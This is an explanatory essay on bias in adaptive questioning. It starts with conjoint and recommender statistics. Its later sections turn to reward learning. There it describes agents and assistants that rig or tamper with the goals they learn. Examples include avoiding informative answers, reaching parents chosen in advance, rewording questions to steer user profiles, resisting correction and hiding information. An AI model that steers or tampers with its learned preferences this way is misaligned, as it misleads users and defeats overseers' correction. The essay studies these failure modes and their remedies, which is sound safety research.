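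Four further tests support the winner's curse as the cause. In the first, Hauser and Toubia removed utility balance from ACA's selection rule. The overall bias fell from 4.21 points to a statistically insignificant 0.11, with partworths ranging from 0 to 100. In the second, they allowed only pairs with the same number of features on each side, for which the theory predicts no bias, and found none.

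The third test varied the number of questions. The bias grew over roughly the first twenty and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia warn that a researcher could mistake this growth for a change in what people want. If a user's estimated liking for handles rose during an interview, the researcher might conclude that the questions had persuaded the user, when only the estimate had changed.

In the fourth test they kept the questions that ACA had selected but drew new random errors for the answers, and the bias became insignificant. The bias therefore came from the connection between the questions and the errors that had led ACA to select them, not from the questions themselves. Likewise, in the example of the handle and the pocket, if the person answered the first question afresh after the system had chosen the second, her new answer would average 1 in both cases, and the estimates would average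 3 and 2.

### The comparison with real respondents

Hauser and Toubia also looked at data from an earlier laptop bag study, in which 88 randomly assigned people answered a fixed set of questions and 80 answered questions that ACA selected. After 16 questions, the partworths from ACA were 42% larger on average. The average value of a handle was $15.54 with the fixed questions and $27.91 with ACA, so a company that planned to charge $20 for one would get opposite advice from the two estimates.

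This gap is much larger than the one in the simulation, and selection can't explain all of it. The two groups contained different people, whose tastes may have differed by chance. Other researchers had suggested that people use more of the answer scale than their preferences warrant when the options are close, which would be a response effect. The theory also predicts that small partworths grow by a larger percentage than big ones. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it wasn't significant.

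Hauser and Toubia estimated that response error was 16% larger for ACA's questions than for the fixed ones, so close comparisons did not produce more careful answers either.

They put the bias at about 12–18% and the ordinary error in people's answers at about 21% of total utility, so the two are similar in size. They called this good news because only decisions that depend on fine differences would change. The comparison slightly understates the problem with ACA, though, because averaging over thousands of customers shrinks random errors but not a bias that pushes everyone's estimates the same way.

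The bias also depends on the selection rule, and adaptive questions do not always inflate estimates noticeably. Polyhedral methods, which pick each question to narrow down the partworths the system is most uncertain about, had a bias of at most 1% in earlier simulations. Hauser and Toubia found no sign of this bias in one such method that asked people to choose a product instead of rating how much they preferred it.

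### Why the selection rule can drop out of the calculation

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the right analysis removes the problem. "Endogeneity" is the econometric term for a link between the questions and the errors or tastes that the model doesn't observe. Their argument relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, which is the probability of those data under each possible value of the quantity.

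Call the user's preferences w. At turn t the system asks question q_t and receives answer a_t, and h_t is the record of all the questions and answers before that turn. The probability of the whole record is a product over the turns:

P(record | w) = Π P(q_t | h_t) × P(a_t | q_t, w)

The first factor is the probability that the policy picks this question, given the record so far. It does not depend on w, because the policy chooses using the user's earlier answers and has no direct access to her preferences. The second factor is the probability of her answer, which depends on w.

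Bayes' rule multiplies this product by the prior and divides by the sum of the same expression over all possible preferences w′:

P(w | record) = P(w) Π P(q_t | h_t) P(a_t | q_t, w) / Σ P(w′) Π P(q_t | h_t) P(a_t | q_t, w′)

The question factors are the same whatever the preferences, so they cancel:

P(w | record) = P(w) Π P(a_t | q_t, w) / Σ P(w′) Π P(a_t | q_t, w′)

When a system chooses its questions from earlier answers, an analyst who knows the questions and answers can ignore how it chose the questions. Statisticians call such a design ignorable.

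In the earlier documentary example, a user starts with a 20% chance of loving documentaries, and a yes to the documentary question raises it to 69%. If the policy asks that question only 70% of the time after her earlier answers, the weights for loving and not loving documentaries become 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126 and 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056. The estimate is then 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.056), which is still 69%.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the policy's purpose. It holds for a policy designed to learn as much as possible and for one designed to steer the profile, provided that neither uses any information about the user beyond the record.

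But a design can be ignorable and still leave a user with a poor profile, as happened to the documentary lover who was asked only about action films. Ignorability means that the system interprets the evidence correctly, but the policy for choosing questions still determines what evidence it collects.

### Error for a person and error for a record

Hauser and Toubia proved that the estimates are too high on average, and Liu and colleagues proved that the rule for selecting questions does not affect the inference. Both results are correct because they concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia average over all the answers a particular person might have given, while Liu and colleagues start from a given set of answers and infer the likely preferences of the person who gave them.

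The two can be compared using the earlier example of a system that stops after a high answer. Suppose half of its users have a true value of 0 and half have a true value of 2, and the errors are again +1 or −1. An answer of +1 could come from a user with a true value of 0 and an error of +1, or from a user with a true value of 2 and an error of −1. These are equally likely, so a Bayesian system estimates 1, which is the average true value among users with that record. A system designed to ask everyone exactly once would reach the same estimate from the same answer, so the stopping rule is irrelevant.

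Half of the users whose true value is 0 answer +1 and get an estimate of 1. The other half answer −1, which nobody with a true value of 2 would do, so the system correctly gives them 0. The average estimate for these users is 0.5, which is too high. Users whose true value is 2 get 1.5 on average, which is too low. Even so, the estimate for each record equals the average true value of the users with that record.

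A developer can test an assistant by giving a simulated user a known taste, running the interview a thousand times and averaging the results. This measures error for a fixed person, and it will show a bias even if the system draws the best possible conclusion from each set of answers. Grouping real users by their estimated score and checking how many in each group love documentaries instead measures error for a given record of answers. A system can pass this second test while consistently underrating people with unusual tastes.

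The second kind of accuracy also requires a correct prior. If 90% of the users had a true value of 0, an estimate of 1 after an answer of +1 would be far too high.

### What happens with many users

Services usually estimate the tastes of a whole population and use that estimate as the starting point for each new user. For this purpose, statisticians often care less about bias than about consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow.

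Suppose 1,000 users all have a true value of 0 and use the stop-or-ask-again system. About 500 answer +1 and stop. Another 250 answer −1 and then +1, and the last 250 answer −1 twice. If the service averages each user's answers and then averages the users, it gets +0.25, and adding more users won't remove this bias. If it instead averages all 1,500 answers from the same interviews directly, the 750 answers of +1 cancel the 750 of −1, and it gets 0.

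Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended Liu and colleagues' argument to systems that let people choose from a menu of options. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether adaptive surveys give reliable estimates. Danaf and colleagues found that the estimates are consistent if the system sets its first questions independently of the user and if the analyst uses all the answers, including those to the first questions.

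The test used 10,000 simulated people choosing monthly transport plans. Each person saw 16 menus, each with three plans and the option of taking none. The plans differed in price, access to public transport, access to bike sharing, and number of taxi-like trips. The first two menus were random. From the third menu on, the system estimated the person's tastes from their earlier choices and showed the three plans, out of ten, that it predicted the person would like most.

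Danaf and colleagues then estimated the population's average tastes twice, once with all the menus and once without the first two. In the table, one unit is worth $100 a month. The last column is the value of having any plan at all, apart from its features.

| Menus in the analysis | Public transport (true average 1.000) | Any plan (true average −0.500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.960 | −0.501 |
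| 3 only | 1.911 | +0.994 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.983 | −0.516 |
| 3 to 8 | 1.041 | −0.264 |
| 1 to 16 | 0.985 | −0.507 |
| 3 to 16 | 1.001 | −0.417 |

In an analysis of only the third menu, public transport seems to be worth $191 a month instead of $100. The average person seems willing to pay $99 for a plan, when in fact they would pay $50 to avoid having one. This happens because people who had chosen public transport earlier were offered more of it in the third menu. An analysis that leaves out the earlier choices treats this menu as unrelated to their tastes.

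The error shrinks as the analysis includes more menus, because each later menu depends partly on choices that are in the data. Danaf and colleagues say they have no general proof of this. The estimated value of having a plan was still off by $8 after menu 16, about four times the standard error. A second selection rule, which offered the three plans most similar to the last one chosen, produced much the same pattern.

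The simulation shows how much the omission can distort the estimate, but its conditions favored the full analysis. The simulated people had stable tastes and chose in the way the statistical model assumed, while users of a real service may not meet either condition.

Danaf and colleagues also suggest an explanation for Hauser and Toubia's simulated bias. ACA selected questions using people's initial statements about each feature, but Hauser and Toubia left those statements out when they estimated the partworths, which breaks the condition for consistency. This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate in the example with the handle and the pocket uses every answer and is still biased for a single person. With 1,000 such people, though, a single regression on all their answers would recover the correct values of 3 and 2.

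### When the selection rule cannot be ignored

The cancellation holds only if the question factors do not contain the user's preferences and the answer factors are right. Several ordinary practices violate one of these conditions.

Discarding earlier answers can bias the estimate. A service with millions of users may drop old choices to save computation, as in the analysis without the first two menus. Splitting the data can have the same effect. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips and uses all earlier answers to design the next question. A researcher who then analyses the urban trips separately leaves out suburban answers that helped shape the urban questions.

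Bias can also arise when the assistant picks questions using information that its profile model leaves out. Suppose 20% of a film service's users love documentaries, and the service asks about documentaries only if a user's browsing history suggests an interest in them. Suppose also that 60% of documentary lovers have such a history, compared with 10% of other users. Being asked is then evidence that a user loves documentaries. Among the users who get the question, 60% do, since 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After a yes, the correct probability is 93%, but a profile model that omits the browsing history would start from 20% and give 69%.

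The remedy is to include the extra information in the model. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, two of whom had written the original critique, did this in a study of 2,255 wine drinkers, reported in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007). They used people's initial statements both to select questions and to estimate preferences, and cited Liu and colleagues as the reason.

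Users can also break the condition by skipping questions for reasons related to their tastes. If 10% of documentary lovers skip the documentary question and 50% of other people do, a skip should lower the estimated chance that a user loves documentaries from 20% to about 5%. A system that treats skips as missing data leaves it at 20%. Ordinary film ratings have the same problem because people choose which films to rate.

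Inverse propensity scoring, a standard correction for bias in recommender data, gives more weight to ratings that were unlikely to appear. According to *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025), earlier corrections assumed that the unmeasured influences on the data were independent of one another. The paper drops that assumption and models the process that generates the data. Its method still needs a good account of why some ratings are missing, and the ratings alone may not provide one.

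Finally, the model of how people answer may be wrong. Some early polyhedral methods assumed that people never make mistakes. Each answer ruled out every set of partworths inconsistent with it, so one careless choice could permanently exclude the person's true preferences. Toubia and colleagues changed the method to allow for errors.

In the documentary example, if the model gives documentary lovers a 90% chance of saying yes and other people a 10% chance, a mistaken no lowers the estimate from 20% to 2.7%. A yes to a second, equally informative question brings it back to 20%, and another yes raises it to 69%. If the model assumes that documentary lovers always say yes, the first no lowers the estimate to zero, and no later answer can raise it. An adaptive policy may do similar harm even with the right model, because at 2.7% it will probably never choose another question about documentaries.

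Pooling people with different tastes is another modelling mistake. Suppose Ann values a handle at 1 and a pocket at 3, Ben values them the other way round, and neither makes errors. After the first comparison, the system asks each of them about the feature they value less, and both answer 1. A single regression that treats them as one type estimates the value of both features at 1, though the true average is 2. Combining each person's own two answers gives the correct values for both people. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of people with varied tastes, a pooled regression of this kind gave partworths 41% lower than fixed questions did.

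If preferences change during the interview, or answers depend on wording or order, the model must also account for these effects. Danaf and colleagues assume stable preferences and say their result extends to changing preferences only if the model describes the change.

### Lessons from active learning

If the system's model is wrong, the questions it selects can determine which wrong conclusion it reaches. Suppose a man likes his coffee best with two sugars, but the system assumes that his enjoyment rises or falls in a straight line as the sugar increases. It will conclude that he wants as much sugar as possible if it asks only about zero, one and two sugars, and that he wants none if it asks only about two, three and four. He answers truthfully in both cases, and more questions from the same range would only make the system more confident in its wrong conclusion.

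Researchers in machine learning have studied this problem under the name of active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that people should label for it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, note that the chosen examples are not typical, so the average error on them misstates the average error on everything. Their correction gives each example a weight:

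v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × p_m) − 1]

N is the number of available examples, M is the number the algorithm will pick, and p_m is the probability it gave to the m-th example it picked. Suppose an assistant will ask 10 of 100 possible questions. If its first question had a 5% chance of being picked, five times the chance under random choice, the answer gets a weight of 0.27. If the chance was only 0.2%, the weight is 4.64.

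The correction works only if every remaining example has some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a question the system would never ask. This gives a statistical reason for the old advice to mix a few random films into every list. Farquhar and colleagues similarly suggest picking at random with a small fixed probability and following the usual rule the rest of the time.

The weights improved results in linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted line, as in the coffee example. In neural networks they were often useless or harmful. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) repeats the explanation that two biases partly cancel. Active learning picks examples that are hard to predict, which makes the measured error too high, while overfitting the training data makes it too low. Removing only the first bias can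 therefore make the network worse.

These results concern models trained on many examples and may not carry over to a profile built from one person's five answers. They also don't contradict Liu and colleagues. Bayesian updating needs no such weights if the model and the prior are right. The weights are useful when the model is only an approximation and the designer wants it to work reasonably well across the whole catalogue.

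### How much the prior still decides

Consistency is a promise about large amounts of data, and a new user gives very little. After a few questions, much of her profile still comes from the prior. In a simple model where both tastes and answer errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the user's mean answer, and the prior's share is

σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

If the system asks about a taste, and the variance of the errors is four times the variance of that taste among users, the prior's share of the estimate is 80% after one answer, 50% after four and 20% after sixteen. The share stays at 100% for a taste that the system never asks about and that is unrelated to the others.

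Toubia and colleagues' simulations show how much the prior can matter. Each simulated person answered eight questions about products with four features. The researchers analysed the same answers with two priors, one that treated all partworths as equally likely and one that roughly matched the true distribution. When people had similar tastes and answered accurately, the better prior reduced the error from 0.746 to 0.474, measured relative to the average size of a partworth. Switching from fixed questions to the best adaptive ones then reduced it only to 0.422.

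When tastes varied more and answers were noisier, the better prior reduced the error from 0.705 to 0.658, and adaptive questions then reduced it by slightly more, to 0.598. The prior helped most when people had similar tastes. The researchers could supply a good prior because they had created the simulated people.

A real service has to estimate its prior from earlier users. If it drops their first answers, as in the transport simulation, it may conclude that people value public transport at $191 a month when the true figure is $100. It then starts from that inflated figure for each new user, and if it asks only a few questions, the answers may not correct it much.

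## When an assistant can steer what it learns

Hauser and Toubia's simulations did not reward the system for overvaluing laptop bag handles, but an assistant rewarded for satisfying the profile it infers can gain by skewing that profile. Suppose a film service scores its assistant by how well its recommendations match each user's inferred profile. If the catalogue has many comedies but few documentaries, the assistant can raise its score by finding better documentaries or by ending up with more profiles that favour comedy. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an agent that follows its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning.

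*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyses an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, while also trying to maximise it. In an assistant that asks about preferences, the profile serves as the reward function. The paper doesn't discuss recommenders or clarifying questions, so applying its results to them is an inference, but a small one, because choosing which question to ask is a kind of action.

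### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process, ρ, is a rule that turns a complete history h (everything the agent did and observed) into a probability for each possible reward function R. The agent's policy π picks its actions. Its prior ξ gives a probability to each environment μ, where an environment includes how every person would answer every question. The agent's expected score is

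V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

The history affects the agent's score in two ways. R(h) measures how well the agent did by the standard R, and P(R | h, ρ) determines which standard applies. So the agent can raise its score by doing better or by changing the standard.

Learning is uninfluenceable if the standard depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be some fixed rule η, linking environments to reward functions, for which

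P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Unriggable learning is a weaker property that concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. Learning is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h) is the same for every policy π

Learning is riggable if, from some point in the interaction onwards, the agent's choice of actions can change the result it expects on average. Otherwise, it is unriggable. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because an agent can't expect its actions to change facts that it is merely finding out.

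### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the three properties with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, so it brings a reward of 10, while the doctor's goal brings 1. The learning rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

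| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

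If the parents agree, the family already has a single answer, and the child can learn it from either of them. The expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks.

If the parents answer independently, the expected reward is again 5.5 either way, so the child can't aim for the easier goal. But the choice of parent can still determine the goal. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banker is the right goal. The child can't tell from her answer whether the father agrees, so this certainty is justified only if banker is the right goal in both cases. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning makes doctor the right goal for this family. No fixed fact about the family can make both goals right, so the learning is influenceable.

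If the parents disagree and the child knows what each will say, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It can get a reward of 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father.

The child will even give up points to make this choice. Suppose asking the mother reduces the score by 1 point under either goal. A banker would do better to ask the father (10 instead of 9), and so would a doctor (1 instead of 0). The child still asks the mother, because becoming a banker with 9 points beats becoming a doctor with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if the designer replaces its possible goals with suitable others.

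The second and third cases differ only in what the child knows. If the child overhears both parents talking the night before, an unriggable process becomes riggable, even though the rule for learning from answers stays the same. Similarly, an assistant that gets better at predicting its users' answers may become able to steer the profiles it builds of them, even if its developers don't change the rule for building profiles.

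### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of a reward for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

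The swap changes when each goal occurs but not how often. An assistant could similarly keep the share of documentary profiles at the correct 20% while giving them to the wrong users, and a check on the overall share would not detect the error.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested describing the distinction in the language of clinical trials. Unriggable learning seems to require that the agent's choices have no average effect on the learned goal, while uninfluenceable learning seems to require that they have no effect in any individual case. For example, a drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but it does affect individual patients.

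*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, a short post on the average condition, lists ways for an AI to handle a question about human values. The AI could avoid asking, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If the two answers are equally likely at the start, all five options leave the average unchanged.

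Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward functions, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the goals in the new process can be odd. For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction makes the true goal 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say banker, and half of each when they would disagree. These average out to the right goal after every possible answer, though no parent recommended either mixture.

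### What a Bayesian assistant can expect from a question

If an assistant updates its beliefs correctly, it can't expect any question to move its estimate of a user's taste in a chosen direction. Suppose it asks question q and may receive any answer a. Its expected estimate after the answer is

Σ_a P(a | q) × P(taste | a, q) = Σ_a P(taste and a | q) = P(taste | q) = P(taste)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up, over every possible answer, the probability that the user has the taste and gives that answer. The third holds if the assistant chose the question using only what its estimate already includes, because the choice then gives no new information about the user's taste.

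In the film example, the documentary question has a 26% chance of a yes, which raises the estimate from 20% to 69%, and a 74% chance of a no, which lowers it to 2.7%. The average is 0.26 × 69% + 0.74 × 2.7%, or 20%. For the action film, which 30% of documentary lovers and 60% of other people like, a yes has a 54% chance and lowers the estimate to 11%, while a no has a 46% chance and raises it to 30%. The average is again 20%. A series of questions can't change the average either, because the expected estimate after each question equals the estimate before it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

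Questions can still make the assistant more or less certain. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduced the results of Armstrong and colleagues, gives the example of an AI whose goal depends on how a hidden coin has landed. If the AI looks, it becomes certain of one goal, and if it doesn't, it stays at 50-50. Looking changes the spread of its later beliefs but not their average. But if the AI can turn the coin over, it can set its own goal.

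The result also concerns what the assistant expects across all the users it might be talking to. The documentary question raises the estimate to about 63% on average among actual documentary lovers and lowers it to about 9% among other people. The assistant can't exploit this difference if it doesn't know which kind of user it has.

#### When the question-picker knows more than the profile

An assistant could steer what it learns if the part that picks questions had information that the part that infers preferences lacked. Suppose the question-picking part knows from a user's browsing history that she loves documentaries, but her profile starts with a documentary score of 20%. Suppose also that she answers every question truthfully. The assistant can expect the documentary question to raise the score to about 63%, or it can keep the score at 20% by asking about something unrelated. If the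 history also shows that she enjoys a certain action film, asking about that film will lower the score to 11%.

The child who knows both parents' answers is in the same position. Its learning rule ignores an answer until a parent gives it, so the child can choose which answer to learn from by choosing which parent to ask. An assistant that keeps a separate written profile, and updates it only from users' replies to questions, can similarly predict answers it has not recorded.

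The remedy is again to include the extra information in the profile's model. By the question-picker's estimates, no question would then shift the profile in either direction on average.

#### When the format of a question changes the answer

The assistant can also steer the profile through the format of a question. This happens when two formats would draw different answers from the same person, as in the casino experiments, but the profile treats them as equivalent. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of being a documentary lover. A neutral question gets a yes from 90% of documentary lovers and 10% of other people, while a leading one gets a yes from 95% and 40%. The leading question therefore gets a yes 51% of the time. If the system interprets the answer as if the question had been neutral, the expected estimate is 0.51 × 69% + 0.49 × 2.7%, or about 37%. The assistant can expect to nearly double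 the documentary score by rewording the question.

With the correct probabilities for the leading version, a yes would raise the estimate only to 37%, a no would lower it to 2%, and the average estimate would be 20%. So a system that knows how wording affects answers can correct for it. Armstrong and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an algorithm gets an indirect reward when a user correctly types a secret password, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it.

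This correction assumes that the user has a taste that the two formats measure with varying accuracy. The casino players, who reversed themselves between choosing and pricing, may have had no such taste. If a profile accepts either kind of answer as the user's preference, the two formats are like the two parents. The assistant's choice of format would decide which preference it recorded, even if it couldn't predict how the answers would differ. If it could predict that, it could choose the preference by choosing the format, just as the child could choose its career.

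#### Whether language models update this way

The argument from expected beliefs applies only to an assistant that updates correctly, and language models often don't. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's opinion at the start of its reasoning predicts which way the opinion will move. They fitted the equation

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

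For a correct Bayesian, β₁ should be zero. A positive value means the model's beliefs tend to drift further in the direction they already leaned. If β₁ were 0.1, a belief that started at 80% would rise by 6 percentage points more, on average, than one that started at 20%.

He and colleagues had a second model rate the beliefs at the beginning and end of each piece of reasoning. The topics were forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. They found this entrenchment across models, topics and prompts, and models with higher scores were less accurate on questions with known answers. The models they tested included GPT-4o and Llama 4, which are no longer the newest.

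*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to language-model agents and notes that noise in the measured beliefs biases it. A measurement error that makes the starting belief look too high also makes the later change look too low, which pushes β₁ down and can hide entrenchment.

Neither test involved asking users about their preferences, but an assistant with this fault could drift towards its first guess about a user even without a reward for it. If such an assistant were rewarded for its final profile, the martingale result would not guarantee that it couldn't steer.

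### What the agents did in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues built a small version of the career example to see how agents would behave. The agent moves around a grid of four squares by three. Money lies one square north of its starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. The first parent the agent reaches fixes its goal, and if it reaches neither, its goal remains half banker and half doctor.

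The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if asked. They treated the mother's answer as correct when scoring both agents. The table gives the value of each agent's learned policy.

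| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walks back for the money. It loses 0.4 points by making the trip and learns nothing from it, but without the trip its goal would stay half banker and half doctor, and it would earn only about half as much for the money. An assistant might likewise ask a user a question with a predictable answer because it needs the answer on record.

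In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents because either one would commit it to being a doctor. It goes directly to the money and credits itself with half the banker's reward, but its true score is −0.1. Similarly, an assistant for a film service with few documentaries might never ask about them because a yes would make its job harder.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes a similar way to avoid an answer. An AI has to learn from two guards, one of whom always lies, whether humans prefer cake or death. It must be sure which guard tells the truth before it asks him. If death is easier to provide and the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake", it can avoid the answer by never becoming sure. A rule such as "update the profile only after the user confirms it" might let an assistant avoid an unwanted update in the same way.

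In the third, unriggable case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, which saves 0.2 points. Half the time the parents agree and no harm results. When they disagree, the agent pursues the wrong goal and ends up with −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The agent could not aim for the easier goal, but a trivial difference in walking distance still decided which parent it asked. An assistant might similarly settle on the quickest question format, regardless of how that format affects the answers.

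These scores depend on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have done better than the counterfactual one in the third case. The agents also knew the exact probabilities in a world of twelve squares. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but we can't infer from it how often they would happen in a trained assistant.

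### The counterfactual method

The counterfactual agent avoids these problems because its goal doesn't depend on what it actually does. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a message in an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the goal. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can set the goal by writing the message itself. But if we tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had we never switched it on, writing a message won't change the goal.

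To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy π, and the goal in each environment is what the agent would have learned there by following that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side contains the default policy but not the agent's real one, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

An assistant that asks about preferences could use a fixed list of neutral questions as its default. It could still ask other questions, but it would treat the answers only as evidence of how the user would have answered the list. A leading question would then be a poor choice, because many people who say yes to it would have said no to the neutral version. No source here tests such an assistant, and its results would depend heavily on the list. If two question formats draw different answers, the designer decides which answer counts by choosing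 which format goes on the list. The method would also preserve any gaps the list creates, such as a profile that leaves out documentaries because the list never asks about them.

The assistant would also have to predict the answers in an interview that never took place. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn to do this if the same stable causes operate in the real conversation and the hypothetical one. They warn that this can take a lot of computation, and that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the man choosing his first stroller pushes a heavy one halfway through the conversation and decides he wants a light one. An assistant bound to the fixed list might disregard this preference, even though it is better informed than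 anything else he has said.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. A learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. They may even have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can use. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and correct.

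### Other ways to remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. In their main example, an agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. The agent gets the right reward function if it passes the user, and it can also change the reward function itself. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

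One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by making a future reward function easier to satisfy. But if the agent foresees that a new reward function would change its behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Similarly, an assistant would stop asking questions once it had a profile of the user. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this problem if it plans as though its current reward function would control all its future actions. That agent neither resists correction nor seeks it, and in the example it gathers diamonds.

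In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) take another approach, collecting people's approval separately from the actions the agent takes. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of ways feedback can go wrong, and report that it works in complex 3D environments.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss direct learning, in which the agent tries to satisfy the user's real preferences and treats her answers purely as evidence of them. Under their assumptions, the only reason such an agent has to influence the answers is to make them more informative. That is usually welcome, but it might lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. Because nobody observes the real preferences directly, the designer must specify how likely a user with each preference is to give each answer. If the designer gets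 this wrong for leading questions, the system will misinterpret the answers, as it did in the example where rewording nearly doubled the documentary score.

An agent that can't influence the goal it learns may still manipulate the user. In a reply to *Learning and manipulating learning*, one reader imagines an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The agent can't influence what it learns, because the goal never changes, but it has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The reader concludes that the mathematical property needs further constraints to do what its name implies. In a film assistant, an uninfluenceable profile would record what the user wanted, but the assistant could still change her taste afterward to suit the catalogue.

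### Assistance games

Assistance games are the best-developed form of direct learning. A human and an assistant share one reward, which depends on the human's preferences θ. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to infer it from her actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares this to a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. In an assistance game, however, the receiver tries to maximise the sender's utility.

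The film assistant would then gain nothing from a false "comedy" profile, because its reward would depend on whether the user enjoyed the films. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this removes the incentive to deceive in assistance games. Assistance games also give the assistant a motive to ask useful questions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) recounts an argument by Shah and colleagues that active learning emerges by itself when one policy handles both learning and acting.

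Even an assistant that shares the user's goals may have reason to hide information from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that this can happen when the user picks whatever looks best at the moment. Suppose a service offers a comedy and a documentary, and the documentary has terrible reviews. Everyone who sees the reviews picks the comedy, so the service learns nothing about their tastes. If it hides the reviews, documentary lovers pick the documentary. They may waste an evening on a bad film, but the service learns what they like and gives them better recommendations afterwards.

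Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the user plays optimally or has a channel for telling the assistant her preferences. This is an argument for clarifying questions, because an assistant that can ask has less need to set up choices that reveal her preferences. A different incentive arises if the user makes more mistakes when she has more information, because the assistant may then leave information out to make her decision easier.

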